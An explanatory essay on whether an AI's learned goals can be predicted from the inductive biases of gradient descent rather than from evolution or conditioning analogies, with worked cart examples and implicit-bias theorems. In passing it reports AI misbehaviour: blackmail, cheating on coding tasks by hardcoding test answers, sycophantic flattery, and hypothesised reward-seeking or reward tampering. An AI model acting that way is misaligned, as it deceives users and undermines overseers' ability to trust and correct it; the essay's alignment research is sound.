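# Predicting an AI's goals from the inductive biases of gradient descent instead of from evolution or conditioning

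## Why training data does not settle what an AI will pursue

Current AI systems are neural networks, programs that get their behavior from training rather than from hand-written rules. Developers supply data and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts the network until it scores well. But many different networks would score equally well on the same training, and some of them would behave quite differently afterwards. Predicting what an advanced system will pursue therefore requires working out which of these networks training is likely to produce. Some writers reason by analogy with biological evolution, and others by analogy with animal conditioning. Other researchers think the prediction should be based on the kinds of solutions gradient descent tends to select, such as simple functions or solutions that fill much of the space of possible networks.

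### Gradient descent and reward

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, which fix the output it gives for each input. Training, in the account of the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), means choosing the parameters that minimize a cost function. Most researchers call this cost the loss: a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The loss depends on the parameters in too tangled a way for anyone to solve for the best ones directly, so gradient descent proceeds by small steps. It computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

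θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the step length.

Suppose a network has one parameter, *w*, and outputs *wx* for input *x*, and its only training example says that input 2 should give 6. With squared error as the loss, L = (2*w* − 6)². At *w* = 1 the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so a step with learning rate 0.05 raises *w* to 1.8 and cuts the loss to 5.76. The next step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps approach *w* = 3. A real network has millions or billions of parameters, which all change at once, and far too much training data to use in full at every step. The usual solution is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes as drawing a small random batch of examples at each step and following the average gradient over that batch.

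In reinforcement learning there are no correct answers to copy. The system, which researchers call an agent, acts, and receives a numerical score, the reward. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the basic method for turning that score into a gradient to the product of two quantities:

Δθ ∝ Ψ ∇ log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, and its gradient gives the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. Ψ is a number that scores the outcome. The parameters move in that direction if Ψ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Reward enters the formula only as a multiplier on the gradient for an action the agent has already taken, and no term represents the aim, if any, that the action served.

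Developers train large language models in several stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict how a document continues, using a large body of books, articles, code and forum conversations (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, *The Persona Selection Model*, 2026). Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on narrower data or with rewards, so that it answers more in the way they want.

### Two goals with the same reward

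Suppose a firm uses reinforcement learning to train a cart to take parcels to a loading bay. In every training episode, the bay door is the only yellow thing in the warehouse. The cart earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the door and 0 when it does not. Training could produce a cart that steers toward the loading bay or one that steers toward yellow things. Both carts would make the same moves and earn the same reward throughout training. If the firm then painted the bay door grey and a storage closet yellow, the yellow-seeking cart would take parcels to the closet.

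This cart is simple enough to do the calculation by hand. Suppose it scores a door as *Bb* + *Yy*, where *b* is 1 if the door belongs to the loading bay, *y* is 1 if the door is yellow, and *B* and *Y* are the cart's two parameters. Suppose also that it drives to the door with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Each time it earns the reward by doing so, *B* rises by η(1 − *p*)*b* and *Y* by η(1 − *p*)*y* under Lambert's formula. Since *b* and *y* both equal 1 in every training episode, the two parameters always rise by the same amount, and their difference keeps its initial value. After the repainting, the grey bay scores *B* and the yellow closet scores *Y*, so the cart's choice between them depends only on that difference.

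Training would benefit from an episode that separates the two goals, but not from a million more episodes with a yellow bay. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls an episode that separates the goals a "distinguishing" level, and gives the example of a mouse that may be after the cheese or after the corner where the cheese usually lies. The firm could add a few grey doors to the training, but it has to think of doing so, and a real environment contains many features that happen to coincide with reward. At least one feature, that the episode is part of training, coincides with reward by definition.

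That last feature makes the problem more serious for capable systems than for carts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives reinforcement learning favors, lists several motives that would each earn the highest reward in the same training run. A system might want reward itself, seek a high score only as a means to some long-term goal, or have several narrower drives that together produce the rewarded behavior. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that these motives can lead to radically different behavior after deployment even when behavior in training was identical.

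When several goals would earn the same reward in training, something other than the reward must determine which one the AI learns. This is called inductive bias, and it includes whatever makes a learning method favor one solution over another when both fit the training data. AISafety.info, an introductory site, gives the example of someone who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines in both directions. The predictions are tolerable near the data, but far from it the predicted energy falls without end. No amount of extra data would fix this, because the method can only extend straight lines.

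An inductive bias can favor some solutions without ruling out the rest. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) calls this a soft inductive bias and gives the example of a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows steeply with the power of each term. Many such polynomials pass exactly through points that lie on a straight line. The penalty favors the straight line, but the model can still fit a curve if later data require it. Neural networks' preferences for simplicity are mostly soft too. Enough contrary data can overcome them, but nothing opposes them in cases the data don't cover, such as yellow doors.

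### Where the bias comes from

Every part of the training process can contribute, including the architecture, the fixed plan of the network within which the parameters vary. If the cart's camera registered yellow twice as strongly, so that *y* was 2, then *Y* would grow twice as fast as *B* and would also count double in the score. A cart that began with both parameters at zero would end up weighting yellow four times as heavily as the bay, on the same rewards. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, show that even a small change to the architecture can matter. They altered only the non-linearities of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. These are the fixed curves through which its layers pass their numbers. After fitting new curves to a task, they froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch. On four-digit addition,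 these networks learned two to three times faster. On a task of nested arithmetic, the standard transformer matched its training data perfectly but made errors on new problems that the altered one avoided. Few of the gains carried over from one such task to another, and many of the altered designs did worse than the standard transformer on tasks other than the one their curves were fitted to.

Initialization, the random setting of the parameters before training, matters in the cart because if *Y* starts half a point ahead of *B*, it finishes half a point ahead. Whether initialization has a similar lasting effect in a realistic network has to be tested. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a small image classifier many times and varied the scale of its starting parameters. Under plain SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128 images,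 the networks all got more than 99.5% of the training images right. Their accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% at the smallest starting scale to 58.6% at the largest, and training for 5,000 passes through the data left the gap about as wide. The gap shrank to 4.3 points with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each parameter separately, and disappeared under a well-tuned SGD recipe with a higher learning rate. So a preference that holds among untrained networks may not hold among trained ones, and anyone who infers the second from the first needs to explain what training does in between.

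Adam's effect in that experiment shows that the optimizer, the rule for turning gradients into steps, is also a source of bias. In the cart with the strong yellow signal, Adam would move both parameters at the same pace, because it divides each one's step by the typical size of its own gradients. Yellow would then count for twice as much as the bay instead of four times. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, trained small networks from identical starting points on three scrambled versions of a handwriting task in turn. The optimizer Shampoo, which takes account of how parameters affect one another's gradients, produced more compact internal representations than SGD or a version of Adam did, and the network forgot less of the earlier tasks. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes a case closer to the cart's,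 in financial forecasting. The data there are so noisy that networks trained with different optimizers can reach statistically indistinguishable test losses while computing different functions, so a developer can't tell from the test loss which function a network has learned.

The order of the data matters as well as its content. If the cart had first learned to follow yellow signs in a building without a loading bay, *p* would have been close to 1 by the time it reached the bay. The factor (1 − *p*) would then have been close to 0, and *B* would hardly have changed. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) observed a similar effect in agents that learned to seek one object in a maze and then another. When the two objects shared a feature, the value the agents already placed on that feature held back the growth of new values. Reversing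 the order of the stages could change what the agents ended up favoring.

The most important starting point for a language model is the pretrained network, which can imitate a vast range of writers and characters before fine-tuning begins. Marks and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly selects and refines one of them. Rewards may also fail to reinforce behavior that the pretrained model never tries. *The behavioral selection model* gives this as a reason why many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without certain kinds of cheating that their rewards would in theory have favored.

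### Evolution, conditioning and the direct approach

One way to predict an AI's goals is by analogy to evolution, the one earlier case in which a blind optimizing process produced general intelligence. Natural selection favored reproduction but produced people who want food, status, company and entertainment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to…*, a page of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observe that sperm and egg banks offer the chance of hundreds of offspring, yet most people are not interested. Similarly, an AI that paints a barn red on request may have acquired a liking for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors, and most likely a whole collection of such drives. They predict that the learned goals will be related to the training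 target but different from it, and very hard to name in advance.

A conditioning analogy instead compares the AI to an animal learning within its own lifetime. Reward strengthens whatever came just before it, and the learner comes to value reward or the cues that go with it. Similarly, in one hypothesis from AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, a fictional future system called Agent-3 ends up with the goal of getting positive reinforcement, or of scoring highly on the metric that governs it. The psychology of conditioning also offers more exact tools, such as the model Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In that model, each cue present gains strength in proportion to its salience and to the shortfall between the reward and what all the cues together already predicted. The cart's learning rule has nearly the same form, with the strength of the signal in place of salience and (1 −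 *p*) in place of the shortfall. Brown and Young were inspired by this tradition when they set out to predict their agents' choices. Researchers sharply dispute how far either analogy holds for large networks.

The direct approach predicts an AI's goals by studying the training process. Quintin Pope, in a roundup of research on SGD, writes that where the data under-specify the model, inductive biases determine what sort of decision-making process it implements and how it behaves beyond the data. The approach therefore tries to find out what those biases are, by proof or by measurement. For the cart, this means following the two parameters through training. Nobody can do that by hand for a network with billions of parameters, so researchers look for regularities that hold across networks, and the one they favor most is a bias toward simplicity. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes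 a series of findings that the usual architectures and initializations are strongly biased toward simple, compressible functions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends a mathematical version of the idea to agents and concludes that a finite training run may favor a policy that is simpler but less aligned with its designers' intentions.

Such work has to establish whether it can predict which function a network learns when several fit the data and, if so, whether that also predicts a goal. A function here is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. Saying that a system has a goal means that we can usefully describe it as steering toward something, including in situations unlike its training. It is not obvious how to get from the mathematics of a function to such a description. Pope, who is sympathetic to the program, ran into this difficulty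 with the neural tangent kernel, a tool for calculating which functions a network near a given parameter setting learns easily. Pope writes that it is easy to rank those functions by how rapidly they oscillate, but not so easy to rank them by how much they incline the network "towards liking geese." This difficulty is easy to miss in the cart example because the cart's two parameters were labeled, one for the bay and one for yellow, while a real network's parameters have no labels.

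## The case against reasoning from evolution and conditioning

Critics argue that training an AI differs from evolution, and from the popular idea of conditioning, in the respects that matter for goals. The analogies seem useful because we know what natural selection favored and what people turned out to want, and can describe both in ordinary words, such as children, sugar and friendship. If training works in a similar way, we can predict something about an AI's goals without finding them in the network's unlabeled parameters.

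### Selected for one thing, wanting another

Natural selection favored genes that raised inclusive genetic fitness, which counts gene copies passed on through relatives as well as through one's own offspring. Yet it produced people who mostly don't care about fitness. So selecting a system for X need not produce a system that wants X, and developers who train an AI to be helpful may get one that wants something else.

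In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument through a conversation, summarized in *IABIED Book Review*, between two aliens who watch humans evolve. One alien expects humans to eat only what nourishes them and to have sex only when it leads to offspring. The other expects them to acquire drives that merely accompanied reproduction, and to keep those drives after learning what they were for. Humans went on to make contraceptives and sucralose, a sweetener with no calories.

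The book's online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* explains why this might happen. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive the winter long before their brains could connect winter, food and mating. Mutations could produce an urge to bury nuts far more easily than a plan to reproduce. Connecting the taste of sugar to an existing reward system also took few genetic changes, while connecting reward to the concept of nutrition would have taken many more, because the animal had no such concept. Sweetness was a good proxy for nutrition until people could manufacture food, and now the tastiest foods are bad for us.

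Yudkowsky and Soares also expect gradient descent to favor whatever mechanism most easily produces an immediate improvement in behavior. For example, training often reinforced language models for flattering the user, and the models seem to have acquired something like an urge to flatter, which persists even when the user is close to psychosis. They add that the training data fit "do what is helpful" and "do what makes the person say it was helpful" equally well. This problem doesn't depend on an analogy to evolution.

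### What each process adjusts

Quintin Pope objects that an analogy supports a prediction only if the same cause is at work in both cases. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he imagines a car company whose cars sometimes explode because its managers use landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers also have to worry about fires, but they can learn nothing about their own cars from these explosions. Likewise, if we understand why humans ended up indifferent to fitness, and that cause is absent from AI training, we have no reason to mention evolution when predicting an AI's goals, even as an illustration.

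Most of that essay concerns sudden jumps in ability. Pope applies the test to goals at greater length in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), which divides any learning system into three levels:

| What the level does | In a person | In an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the system has learned | Connections between brain cells | Parameters |
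| Applies it to the present situation | Brain activity | Activity in the network |

Evolution changes the genome, which builds a brain with certain reward circuits. What the person comes to want then depends on a lifetime of experience. Gradient descent directly changes the parameters that produce the AI's behavior. The nearest equivalent of evolution in AI would be a program that tested millions of training procedures, running each from scratch and deleting the resulting network.

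Pope concludes from this that evolution never had a chance to make people want genetic fitness. No ancestral human had the concept, so none could value it, and selection can't favor a trait that nobody has. Pope compares the task to landing a plane at a particular airport by shaping its fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. Pope also concludes that an AI, by contrast, will presumably have some concept of human values while gradient descent is still changing the AI.

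The other conclusion is that our ancestors and modern people are two separate training runs, with much the same learning process but different data. When a child today tastes ice cream, the reward circuits for sugar and fat respond, and the child comes to want more. The child learns this taste in a world with ice cream, not in the ancestral environment. The worry about AI concerns a single run, in which a system learns in one situation and then acts in another. Two systems trained on different data will usually differ more than one system does between two settings, so anyone who treats human history as a single run will be too pessimistic about AI.

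The first cart trained with a yellow bay door and then worked in a repainted warehouse, all in a single run. In Pope's account, a modern human is more like a second cart with the same camera and learning rule that was rewarded at the yellow closet from the beginning, so nobody would be surprised to see it drive there.

Pope takes the ice cream example to show that developers shouldn't reward an AI for bad actions. Pope admits that this is hard, because modern reward functions are often learned and nobody knows exactly what they reward. But even perfect rewards would not be enough. The firm in the cart example never rewarded a bad action, and it still could not tell which of two goals the cart had learned. Pope's argument removes one reason to expect an AI to learn the wrong goal, but it gives no reason to expect the AI to learn the right one.

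Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution adjusts a genome while gradient descent adjusts every parameter, but they think this difference makes matters worse. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they point out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, so it has no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Genes that made someone a real friend were a compact way to make someone who looked like one. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate conversational patterns, so it is under less pressure to find the compact solution. They also doubt that having a concept of human values helps much, since a model can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

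Pope doubts that evolution would find simpler functions than gradient descent if both trained the same network, and notes that gradient descent has a strong simplicity bias. The comparison may not make sense, because evolution tuned a learning process while gradient descent tunes the learned model itself. Evidence from biology can't settle whether gradient descent would find real honesty or a large collection of honest-sounding responses. That depends on gradient descent's own biases, which researchers have to measure.

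### How much evidence is left

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope's standard discards evidence a sensible forecaster would use. He argues that finding that humans consciously pursue genetic fitness would have made us more optimistic about AI, so finding that they don't must make us at least a little less optimistic. Likewise, if a company that used landmines as hubcaps had built the best cars in the world, we would want to know that before trusting any other car company.

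Pope's answer is that an observation favors one hypothesis over another only if the two disagree about how likely it was. In the usual notation,

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

One hypothesis is that trained systems tend to want something other than what their training rewards, and another is that they want roughly what it rewards. Human brains receive reward for things like sugar and company, and never for fitness as such, so we should expect people not to care about fitness under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and observing that people don't care about fitness barely changes the odds between the two hypotheses.

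Mowshowitz can be right that the human evidence raises the probability of H₁, even if Pope is right that it does so only slightly. Suppose a forecaster gives H₁ a probability of 30% and thinks there was a 1% chance that people would turn out to be devoted to fitness, which would have lowered H₁ to 10%. Finding that people are not devoted to fitness then raises H₁ to (0.30 − 0.01 × 0.10) / 0.99, or about 30.2%. If the chance had been 30% instead of 1%, H₁ would rise to 38.6%. So the dispute is about how surprising fitness-devoted humans would have been. Pope considers them nearly impossible, and if none of our ancestors had the concept of fitness, the 1% estimate is closer to the truth.

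Mowshowitz also finds little comfort in the idea that human values come from the details of a person's upbringing. If an AI's goals depend on similar details of its training, each new system might turn out differently, because AI companies keep changing their data and methods. Pope agrees that goals depend on these details and asks where else they could come from. This dependence favors studying training directly.

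Jan Kulveit questions whether we understand the human case well enough to apply Pope's test. Pope assumes that when an animal dies, almost everything it learned is lost. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), Kulveit lists many ways animals pass on more than genes, from parental teaching and chemical signals to beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond similarly when the monkey performs a hand action and when it watches another perform it. Kulveit regards this as a large channel for learning by imitation.

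These facts weaken Pope's explanation of sudden gains in ability more than they weaken the argument about goals. Each generation learns partly from what earlier ones left behind, which makes the distinction between one training run and two less clear, but evolution still has to work through a genome. Kulveit also observes that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except ours, and suspects that culture began a second, separate search with its own direction. Yudkowsky and Soares could take this as support, since they expect proxies to fail when new options appear. But humans could equally be a special case, because no AI has yet gone through anything like the start of culture.

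Some writers deny that evolution failed to align humans. *Evolution Solved Alignment* argues that human intelligence enormously increased the quantity that evolution favored. There are about 8 billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. But population size reflects what our drives have led to so far, and the analogy is about the drives themselves. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, one speaker grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ but denies that the differences matter. This speaker argues that fitness is not among our motives, and that parental love has become less closely tied to fitness as people have found more ways to act on that love.

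Many defenders now claim only that evolution is an existence proof that strong selection for X can produce a mind that doesn't want X. Pope's objection doesn't refute this claim, because one counterexample disproves a general rule whatever caused it. But an existence proof only refutes the view that training an AI to be kind is bound to make it want to be kind. It doesn't show how likely the failure is. Others use evolution to notice features of AI training that could lead to unwanted goals. Once they notice that human approval and human benefit coincide in the training data, for example, they can argue from that fact without relying on evolution.

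### Whether evolution selected for fitness

Kaj Sotala rejects the analogy's premise that evolution selected humans for fitness. Sotala argues that evolution selects for particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it selects for them.

Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 of them. One gene, with a pale and a dark version, controls their color. The breeder lets all 36 moths with two pale copies breed, three quarters of the 48 with one of each, and half of the 16 with two dark copies. Each moth that breeds contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation. The pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, which gives it a fitness of 45, and the dark version goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness, not fitness, but whatever a breeder selects for ends up with the higher fitness by definition. The arithmetic would be the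 same if birds had eaten the moths that the breeder kept from breeding.

The traits that natural selection favors also keep changing. Soot from factories made dark moths harder for birds to see in English cities, and pale moths recovered when the air became cleaner. Bacteria may gain an advantage by making a poison and its antidote. Once all the survivors are immune, they do better by no longer making the poison, and then by no longer making the antidote, which makes the poison useful again. An AI developer, by contrast, can reward the same thing throughout training. Sotala concludes that if the comparison holds at all, an AI should follow its training target more closely than humans follow evolution's.

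Sotala also thinks people have kept the drives evolution gave them. People could limit their families long before modern contraception, since many foraging societies practiced infanticide. Having children always required wanting to raise them as well as wanting sex, and most people still want to raise children. In one 2022 survey, 22% of respondents neither had children nor wanted any. Evolution also gave people other desires, which sometimes outweigh the desire for children.

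The best reply is that natural selection doesn't favor traits at random. The breeder chose paleness first, and the fitness figures followed from that choice. In the wild, selection favored dark moths because they survived and reproduced better in sooty cities. Survival and reproduction explain why the favored color changed, so it is reasonable to treat them as what selection was for. Moreover, the worry about AI is that old drives will lead to new behavior, which doesn't require any new drives to appear. Curiosity and the fear of death are ancient, for example, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently.

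Sotala accepts this weaker argument, that a drive may stop serving its original purpose when circumstances change enough, and rejects only the stronger claim that evolution shows AIs will depart catastrophically from what we train them to do. There is also a case against choosing between the two descriptions, because in a cold climate selection for fitness and selection for thick fur are the same process, just as selection for reaching the bay and selection for reaching yellow were the same in the warehouse. When several traits would serve, which one a species ends up with depends on what is easiest to build, and in a network that depends on inductive bias.

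The breeder in Sotala's example suggests a closer comparison. The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that training a model for a particular task is more like breeding than natural selection. Breeders, like developers, have a purpose, and can watch the results and adjust. But breeders still work through a genome, so the comparison does little to answer Pope. They also judge animals by how they behave, so it doesn't help distinguish two goals that produce the same behavior.

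### What reward does to a network

The simplest form of the conditioning analogy leads to a different prediction, that a system trained with reward will want reward. Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this misunderstands what reward does. In the kind of reinforcement learning that Lambert's formula describes, reward scales a change to the parameters. Turner suggests calling it a "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting pleasure.

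Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to that action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but that would only make it more inclined to press it again. Training has strengthened only decisions about trash, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to want this. Turner would count the robot as a reward optimizer only if it reliably chose reward over clean floors when it could have just one.

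One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for fitness but did not produce people who pursue fitness. Turner also argues that training selects equally for everything that coincides with reward, so this selection gives no special reason to expect agents to learn to seek reward. But Turner notes that training might still favor reward-seeking because it is useful across tasks. An agent that solves mazes and writes sonnets receives reward for both, so a tendency to seek reward would grow stronger in every task, while habits specific to mazes would grow stronger only in mazes.

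Another objection relies on theorems showing that certain reinforcement learning methods end with the policy that earns the most reward. One such method, value iteration, keeps a table of how valuable each situation is and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to those that lead to it. After enough repetitions, a huge reward on the other side of the world affects what the agent does here. Turner remarks that a learner with this guarantee would have to cross the world to take cocaine if the reward were large enough. The guarantee requires the learner to try everything or already know where everything leads. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so we can't use the theorems to predict what real agents will want.

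Turner's argument is weakest where it moves from actions to thoughts. The essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. Turner corrected this in November 2022, because it is not true of policy-gradient methods in general, and now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The gradient changes every parameter that affects the probability of an action, and some of these might have little to do with trash. Which tendencies grow depends on what the network already computes and how easily a small change to those computations would alter the action. Turner expects changes to follow existing concepts. For example, someone who already runs away from wolves may start running away from all large furry animals after being frightened by one bear.

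That leaves more room for reward-seeking in language models, which learn the concept of reward in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since abandoned the argument that reward-seeking thoughts would arrive too late to become a main goal, and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022. Turner still distinguishes it from ordinary cheating. A model that writes the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but this doesn't show that it would give up the task for the sake of the score.

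Turner's argument therefore refutes the inference from "reward trained it" to "it wants reward," but not the whole psychology of conditioning. The Rescorla–Wagner model does not assume that the animal wants reward as such, and its predictions depend on the kind of training details that Turner thinks matter.

### Predictions that could fail

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu of the AI company Mechanize argue that the evolution analogy yields no prediction that evidence from current systems could refute. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a mature AI's goals will be practically impossible to predict, except that they will almost certainly differ from ours. As evidence that AIs already have alien drives, they cite blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and antisemitic outbursts from Grok, among other incidents. Barnett and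 colleagues reply that all of this is recognizably human behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to models' good behavior, because training rewarded friendly talk. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is planning to poison everyone.

The complaint is partly fair. Friendly behavior in situations like those in training is weak evidence about an AI's goals, since several goals would produce it. But people use these models every day in situations that never came up in training, and good behavior there should be some evidence about their goals. The cookies are a poor comparison because we know from long experience that coworkers rarely poison anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares also make a counting argument that does not depend on evolution. They argue that many goals would lead an AI to act friendly, and that most of those goals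 would end badly for us.

Critics add that the analogy doesn't help with smaller questions either. We couldn't predict from natural selection that Adam would halve the relative weight of yellow in the cart with the strong yellow signal. Defenders have found some real parallels, but only after the results were known. For example, bacteria that resist antibiotics tend to lose out to ordinary bacteria when no antibiotic is present, and networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs generally do worse overall.

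Barnett and colleagues prefer to compare gradient descent to human learning, because both act directly on the connections that produce behavior. We may be able to predict that a child raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending at interest will condemn it too, but the same upbringing could also produce an adult who condemns it in public and does it in private. Their claim that AIs have human drives is also hard to disprove, because people have blackmailed, cheated, flattered and helped one another, and almost anything a language model does will resemble something that people do.

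Predictions from inductive bias can have the same fault. If someone claims that gradient descent favors simple goals but decides what counts as simple after seeing what the AI learned, the claim can explain any result. "Go to yellow" is simple for a camera that registers color directly, but "go to the loading bay" might be simpler for a language model trained on a lot of text about warehouses. The claim becomes testable when researchers choose the measure of simplicity before training and state the result they expect. The weights calculated for the cart with the strong yellow signal are testable in this way, because a single training run could prove them wrong.

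Turner has proposed a test of this kind for reward-seeking. Researchers would train a system by ordinary reinforcement learning, without telling it to maximize reward or showing it how. The result would count against Turner's view if the system chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function. Researchers can design this test because they already know which goal to look for. They could test a theory of inductive bias in the same way only if it first named the likely goals of a future system.

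## What theorems say gradient descent selects

For some simple models, researchers have worked out exactly which solution gradient descent will reach when many solutions fit the training data. Nobody can adjust these predictions after seeing the outcome. Most of them concern linear models, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Even for these models, the solution depends on the optimizer as well as the data.

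### The widest margin

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of its input by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total, or score, puts the input in one class and a negative total puts it in the other. When some choice of weights gets every training example right, many other choices usually do too. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent moves toward the choice with the largest margin, which keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. If xₙ is a training input and yₙ its label, +1 or −1, this choice points in the direction of

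ŵ = the shortest w for which yₙ(w · xₙ) ≥ 1 for every n

and the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Length here means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For almost all data sets, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded, so it matters less as log t grows.

The loss contains no term for the margin, but margins matter because the usual classification losses fall exponentially as an example's score improves and never reach zero. Once the classifier gets every example right, gradient descent can still lower the loss by making the weights larger. An example with a score of 5 then affects the gradient about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10, so the examples nearest the boundary soon determine the direction of each step.

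The theorem assumes a linear model, data that such a model can classify perfectly, a loss of this shape and a small fixed learning rate. It holds for any starting weights. Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. After t training steps, the distance from that direction is usually proportional to 1/log t, while the training loss is proportional to 1/t. Soudry and colleagues saw similarly slow progress in an image classifier that their theorem does not cover. After 400 passes through the data, it classified more than 99.9% of the training images correctly and had an error of 9.1% on new images. After 4,000 passes, its error on new images had fallen to 8.9%.

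### Four cues at the warehouse

Suppose the firm's cart now has to choose between a door on its left and a door on its right. Its camera registers yellow with strength 2 and three marks of the loading bay (a ramp, a rubber bumper and a number plate) with strength 1 each. The cart subtracts the cue strengths on the right from those on the left. In training, the bay always has all four cues and the other door has none. The input is (2, 1, 1, 1) when the bay is on the left and (−2, −1, −1, −1) when it is on the right, with labels +1 for left and −1 for right.

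If the cart starts with zero weights, both examples push the weights in the same direction, because reversing the input and the label together leaves the gradient unchanged. Every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of (2, 1, 1, 1), so the weights stay proportional to (2, 1, 1, 1). Sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, so it produces weights proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1). With either method, the cart chooses correctly throughout training.

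After the same repainting as before, with the yellow closet on the left and the grey bay on the right, the input is (2, −1, −1, −1), and the two carts score it as follows:

(2, 1, 1, 1) · (2, −1, −1, −1) = 4 − 3 = +1

(1, 1, 1, 1) · (2, −1, −1, −1) = 2 − 3 = −1

The cart trained by gradient descent goes left to the closet, and the one trained by sign descent goes right to the bay. They had the same data, architecture and starting weights, so the optimizer alone determined which cue each cart followed. Training by reward would make no difference, because a reward of 1 for reaching the bay also adds a multiple of (2, 1, 1, 1) to the weights under Lambert's formula.

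Each solution is the simplest by a different measure of the size of its weights. To score 1 on the training examples, the first cart needs weights of (2, 1, 1, 1)/7, with a Euclidean length of 0.38, and the second needs (1, 1, 1, 1)/5, with a length of 0.40. But the largest single weight is 0.29 in the first cart and only 0.20 in the second. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves that Adam approaches the second kind of solution, the classifier with the largest margin relative to its largest weight, provided that the learning rate shrinks gradually and each step uses all the data.

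Their proof leaves out a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that stops Adam from dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam divides every gradient by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) works out how long the change takes. Adam's steps start to resemble those of gradient descent fairly early, but by then the weights are large, so changing their direction takes far longer.

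To estimate the delay for the cart, we can use a simplified Adam that divides each gradient by its own size plus 10⁻⁸. At a fixed learning rate of 0.001, the cart would choose the grey bay for about 50 trillion training steps before it switched to the yellow closet. The theorem about infinite training time therefore gives the wrong prediction for any cart the firm could build.

The starting weights can matter for just as long. Suppose a cart begins with weights (0, 1, 1, 1), perhaps because it learned about bays in a building without yellow doors, and then trains by gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues' theorem implies that it will eventually prefer yellow, but at a learning rate of 0.1 this takes about 38 billion steps, by which time the training loss is around 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

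Batch size can also change which solution an optimizer reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam with one example per step can converge to the same solution as gradient descent on some data sets. Sign descent with momentum, which averages recent gradients before taking the sign, is biased toward the same solution at every batch size. So knowing that a developer used Adam is not enough to predict which solution training favors.

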